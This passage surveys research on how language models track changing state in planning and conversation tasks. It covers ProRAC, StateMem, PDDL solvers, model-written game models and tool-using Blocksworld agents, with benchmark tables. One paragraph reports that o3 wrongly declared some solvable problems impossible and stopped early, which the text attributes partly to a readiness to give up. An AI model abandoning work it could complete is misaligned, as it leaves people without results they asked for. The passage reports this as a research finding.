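|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC | GPT-4o | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| TRAC | GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| TRAC | DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| ActionReasoningBench | GPT-4o | 80% | 83% | 92% |
| ActionReasoningBench | GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| ActionReasoningBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 83% | 93% |
| ACPBench | GPT-4o | 90% | 91% | 92% |
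| ACPBench | GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 83% | 81% |
| ACPBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 92% | 91% |

ActionReasoningBench is the most informative of the three because its sequences have up to 19 actions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gained about 12 points there, much more than from writing the steps in one answer. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing, probably because it makes too many mistakes on single actions.

On ACPBench, DeepSeek-V3's whole loss came from the validation questions, which are about whether a sequence of actions is possible and whether it reaches a goal. Its score on them fell from 92% to 77%. ProRAC checks every action before applying it, so wrongly rejecting one action can make the answer for the whole sequence wrong. Wu and Liu found that models sometimes called valid sequences invalid.

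### Errors that remain

Wu and Liu compare the remaining mistakes to the three classic problems of reasoning about change. Besides failures of persistence and overlooked indirect effects, they found errors about preconditions, which they relate to the qualification problem. The model either fails to recognize that a precondition holds or adds one of its own, which GPT-4o-mini did especially often. The comparison to the qualification problem is loose, since that problem concerns unlisted preconditions and the prompt here lists them all.

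Other mistakes happen before the first action. When a crate stands on a pallet, for example, a model may record the crate's position correctly but list the pallet as clear. The next call receives this error as fact and could allow a second crate on the same pallet.

Long state descriptions also cause problems. In Visitall, a domain about visiting places on a map, the starting description lists every connection between places. On Visitall's state-tracking questions, GPT-4o scored 80% when it answered directly and 53% with ProRAC. The difference is only four questions out of 15, but it fits Wu and Liu's view that so much text makes the relevant facts harder to extract and update.

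### A record that marks what has changed

Real conversations don't come as a list of actions. In one example from *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user mentioned three fish tanks over several sessions, one of them only once and in passing. Asked how many tanks the user had, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered two, although the question itself mentioned the third.

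Their method, StateMem, keeps a separate record of such facts. After every turn, a language model adds new facts, links each to the facts it depends on, and marks old ones that no longer hold. A program then follows the links and flags everything that depended on a replaced fact. In a variation on one of the paper's examples, a team has 1,600 items to label and each annotator can label 320, so the team plans to hire five annotators. Some sessions later, the number of items drops to 1,200.

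| Entry | Depends on | Status after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 items to label | – | replaced, hidden from the model |
| 1,200 items to label | – | active |
| One annotator labels 320 items | – | active |
| Hire five annotators | number of items, items per annotator | active, flagged for rechecking |

When someone asks how many annotators to hire, the model receives the flag but has to calculate that four are now enough, because the program can't. The program also can't flag the plan if the model failed to record the link.

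### How low the scores are

Fan and colleagues built a benchmark of 234 conversations with 322 questions. A program generates the events and computes the answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns the events into dialogue, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro grades the responses. The conversations are designed to make simple shortcuts fail, such as trusting the value that comes up most often. The table compares StateMem with putting the full conversation in the prompt and with some existing memory and search systems.

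| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation in the prompt | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Mem0 | 14.9% | 17.7% |
| A-Mem | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 13.0% | 20.5% |
| GraphRAG | 22.4% | 17.4% |
| StateMem | 23.3% | 36.3% |

Even at its better score, StateMem gets nearly two thirds of the questions wrong. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about half of its answers were the wrong value that the trap was meant to produce. GPT-5.4-Nano, the best of the models that simply read the full conversation, scored 27.7%.

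With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a record that only collected facts scored 17.4%, and marking replaced facts raised this to 29.8%. The full method scored slightly higher without the flags for dependent facts (37.3%) than with them, partly because the flags marked some decisions as doubtful that still held.

A simpler method did much better than StateMem on a sample of 60 conversations. It gave the model the whole conversation and the question together, and asked it to trace each relevant value through all its changes in at most 250 words before answering. When these traces were added to six memory and search systems, the systems scored 57% to 62% with Qwen3.5-9B and 68% to 75% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. StateMem scored 28% with Qwen3.5-9B. When general notes of the same length were added instead, the six systems scored only 25% to 35% and 43% to 57% respectively, so the instruction to trace changes mattered.

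The likely reason is that StateMem has to decide what to record before it knows the question. The benchmark's longest conversations have only about 15,000 tokens, so they fit in a prompt and a model doesn't need a record. A record would be more useful for conversations too long to fit, but this comparison doesn't cover them.

The low scores also come from fairly small models with reasoning mode switched off, and it is unclear how much reasoning would help. On 50 questions from LongMemEval, an existing memory benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 84% right without reasoning and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Fan and colleagues regard StateMem's lead on their own benchmark as an upper limit, because they designed the method around the same kinds of mistakes as the benchmark's traps. On the full LongMemEval, StateMem with DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65.6%, about the same as the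 66.6% for reading the full conversation.

### Formal rules for a solver

A solver can do all the state tracking if the model writes the problem in PDDL. In the system built by La Malfa and colleagues, a language model turns an English description into PDDL rules, a starting state and a goal. A solver such as Fast Downward looks for a plan, and a validator reports errors. The model has up to four rounds to repair the PDDL, then translates the plan back into English.

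The table shows success rates on four PlanBench tasks, averaged over three runs of 50 problems. The models in the "alone" columns wrote the plan themselves.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with solver | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
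| Obfuscated logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

GPT-5.4's gains are much larger than the uncertainty in the grading. When the judge, GPT-5-mini, graded the same answers three times, scores on these tasks varied by at most 10 points. But a solver probably adds less than these gains suggest. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77% on the same four tasks without the solver, while GPT-5.4 averaged 28%. This suggests that GPT-5.4's settings lowered its scores, perhaps by limiting its reasoning. With the solver, GPT-5-mini averaged 92%. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no room to improve.

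The solver did not clearly help either model on three scheduling tasks. On one of them, planning a trip through several cities, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% alone and 3.3% with the solver. According to La Malfa and colleagues, the answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only in the city of departure. If GPT-5.4 does the same, the solver will follow that rule and produce an itinerary that doesn't match the key.

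Formal rules can make a model do worse. On the long one-box Sokoban corridors, using the solver raised GPT-5's score from 34% to 40% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%, possibly because the model still has to count the squares to describe the corridor in PDDL.

### Mistakes that a solver can and can't reveal

In the PDDL rules that Valmeekam and colleagues used for Blocksworld, stacking one block on another has five effects, including that the lower block is no longer clear. If a model leaves out this effect, the planner may put two blocks on the same block, and a validator that uses the same rules will accept the plan.

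Now suppose that the model writes the rules correctly but omits the fact that the hand is empty at the start. The arm can't pick anything up, so the planner finds no plan, which reveals the mistake. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes planners exposing missing objects and incomplete starting facts this way. A mistake that makes a task impossible is therefore much easier to notice than one that makes it too easy.

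Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, report that typical faults in model-written PDDL include invented predicates, wrongly expressed constraints and missing starting facts. They trained a small model to choose which repair to try next. The small model did at least as well as GPT-5-mini at this and cut the cost of choosing from 18 cents per task to less than half a cent.

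The rules can also be ordinary program code. *TESS* (2026), a planning method for household robots, uses Python functions for the preconditions and effects of actions. Similar actions, such as opening a fridge and opening a cabinet, can share a function. The program computes the next state without calling a language model.

### World models that run but don't match

PlanBench describes every precondition and effect, so the model mainly has to translate. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, November 2026) covers situations that are described less completely. Five language models had to describe the players, states, actions and probabilities of nine small games in a form a program can run. Each model did this three times per game, which gave 135 world models.

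All but one passed a strict check for internal errors, but only 28 matched the reference the researchers had written. The comparison ignores names and covers the first three moves.

| Model | Exact matches (of 27) | Share of the reference reproduced | Share of the model's version supported by the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 56% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 | 43% | 41% |
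| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 31% | 14% |

In the games, the models mostly added things that weren't in the rules. One game allows only two levels of bid, but Claude Opus 5's version had four and grew to 101 states. A planner using this version could recommend a bid that doesn't exist in the game, however well it searches.

Not every mismatch is a mistake, because there can be several reasonable ways to describe a game. A version that splits one state into two loses points even if it leads to the same decisions. Results also varied more between games than between models, and Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, had the most exact matches. The score therefore seems to depend partly on how much detail a model adds. Djaffal and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning switched off and didn't test whether the mismatches led to worse plans.

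### Blocks that the model can look at

An agent with live tools can look up the current state instead of predicting it. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a Blocksworld simulation that agents control through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. One tool returns the rules, another returns the current state, and a third checks whether every action in a plan is possible. Four more tools move the blocks. If an action is illegal, the simulation rejects it and returns the reason.

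OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, was tested once on each of 50 scenarios. It was prompted to read the rules and the state, make a plan, check the plan and only then carry it out.

| Type of scenario | Solved (of 10) | Plans tried, average | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | 1.1 | $0.08 |
| Some blocks have to move out of the way first | 7 | 1.7 | $0.30 |
| Impossible goal | 10 | 1.8 | $0.08 |
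| Larger blocks can't go on smaller ones | 7 | 2.2 | $0.50 |
| Only the top two blocks of each stack are visible | 6 | 3.1 | $0.63 |

With ten scenarios of each type, the differences in success could easily be due to chance. The rise in cost and in the number of plans is clearer evidence that hidden blocks make the task harder. If A, B, C and D form a tower, the agent sees only A and B at first, and has to move A before it can see C. It can't write a complete plan at the start, because every action needs a block's name. The scenarios with hidden blocks were the only ones in which o3 called tools with wrong block names.

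o3 recognised all ten impossible goals, while o1-preview had recognised only 27% in an earlier test without tools. Some of this success may come from a readiness to give up, since o3 also declared some solvable problems impossible. Its failures elsewhere included illegal actions and stopping too early. The plan checker can't prevent the second kind of failure, because it confirms only that the actions are possible, not that they reach the goal.

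### Agents that don't look

Access to the state helps only if the agent uses it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) let GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite choose when to check the state. The agents were advised to ask for it when unsure and warned that one illegal action would end the attempt. They checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and they never checked it in 58% of the attempts in which they took at least one action.

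GPT-4o had the best results, solving 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance but only 40% when it acted step by step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the more likely explanation for the drop is that the agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan. The tools can't explain it, because an agent could have used them to read the task, written the same complete plan and carried it out. The lack of checking doesn't fully explain it either, since a model that plans in advance never sees an updated state. About two thirds of all attempts at solvable tasks ended with an illegal action.

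Having the same model review each action beforehand didn't help, because the reviewer had only the same history and couldn't check the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend that a program block illegal actions instead. The simulation that o3 used already does this, and o3 still failed 12 of the 40 solvable scenarios. These four models are older and don't run in reasoning mode, so newer agents may check more often. The studies of ProRAC, StateMem, solvers, model-written games and live tools described here include no results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.
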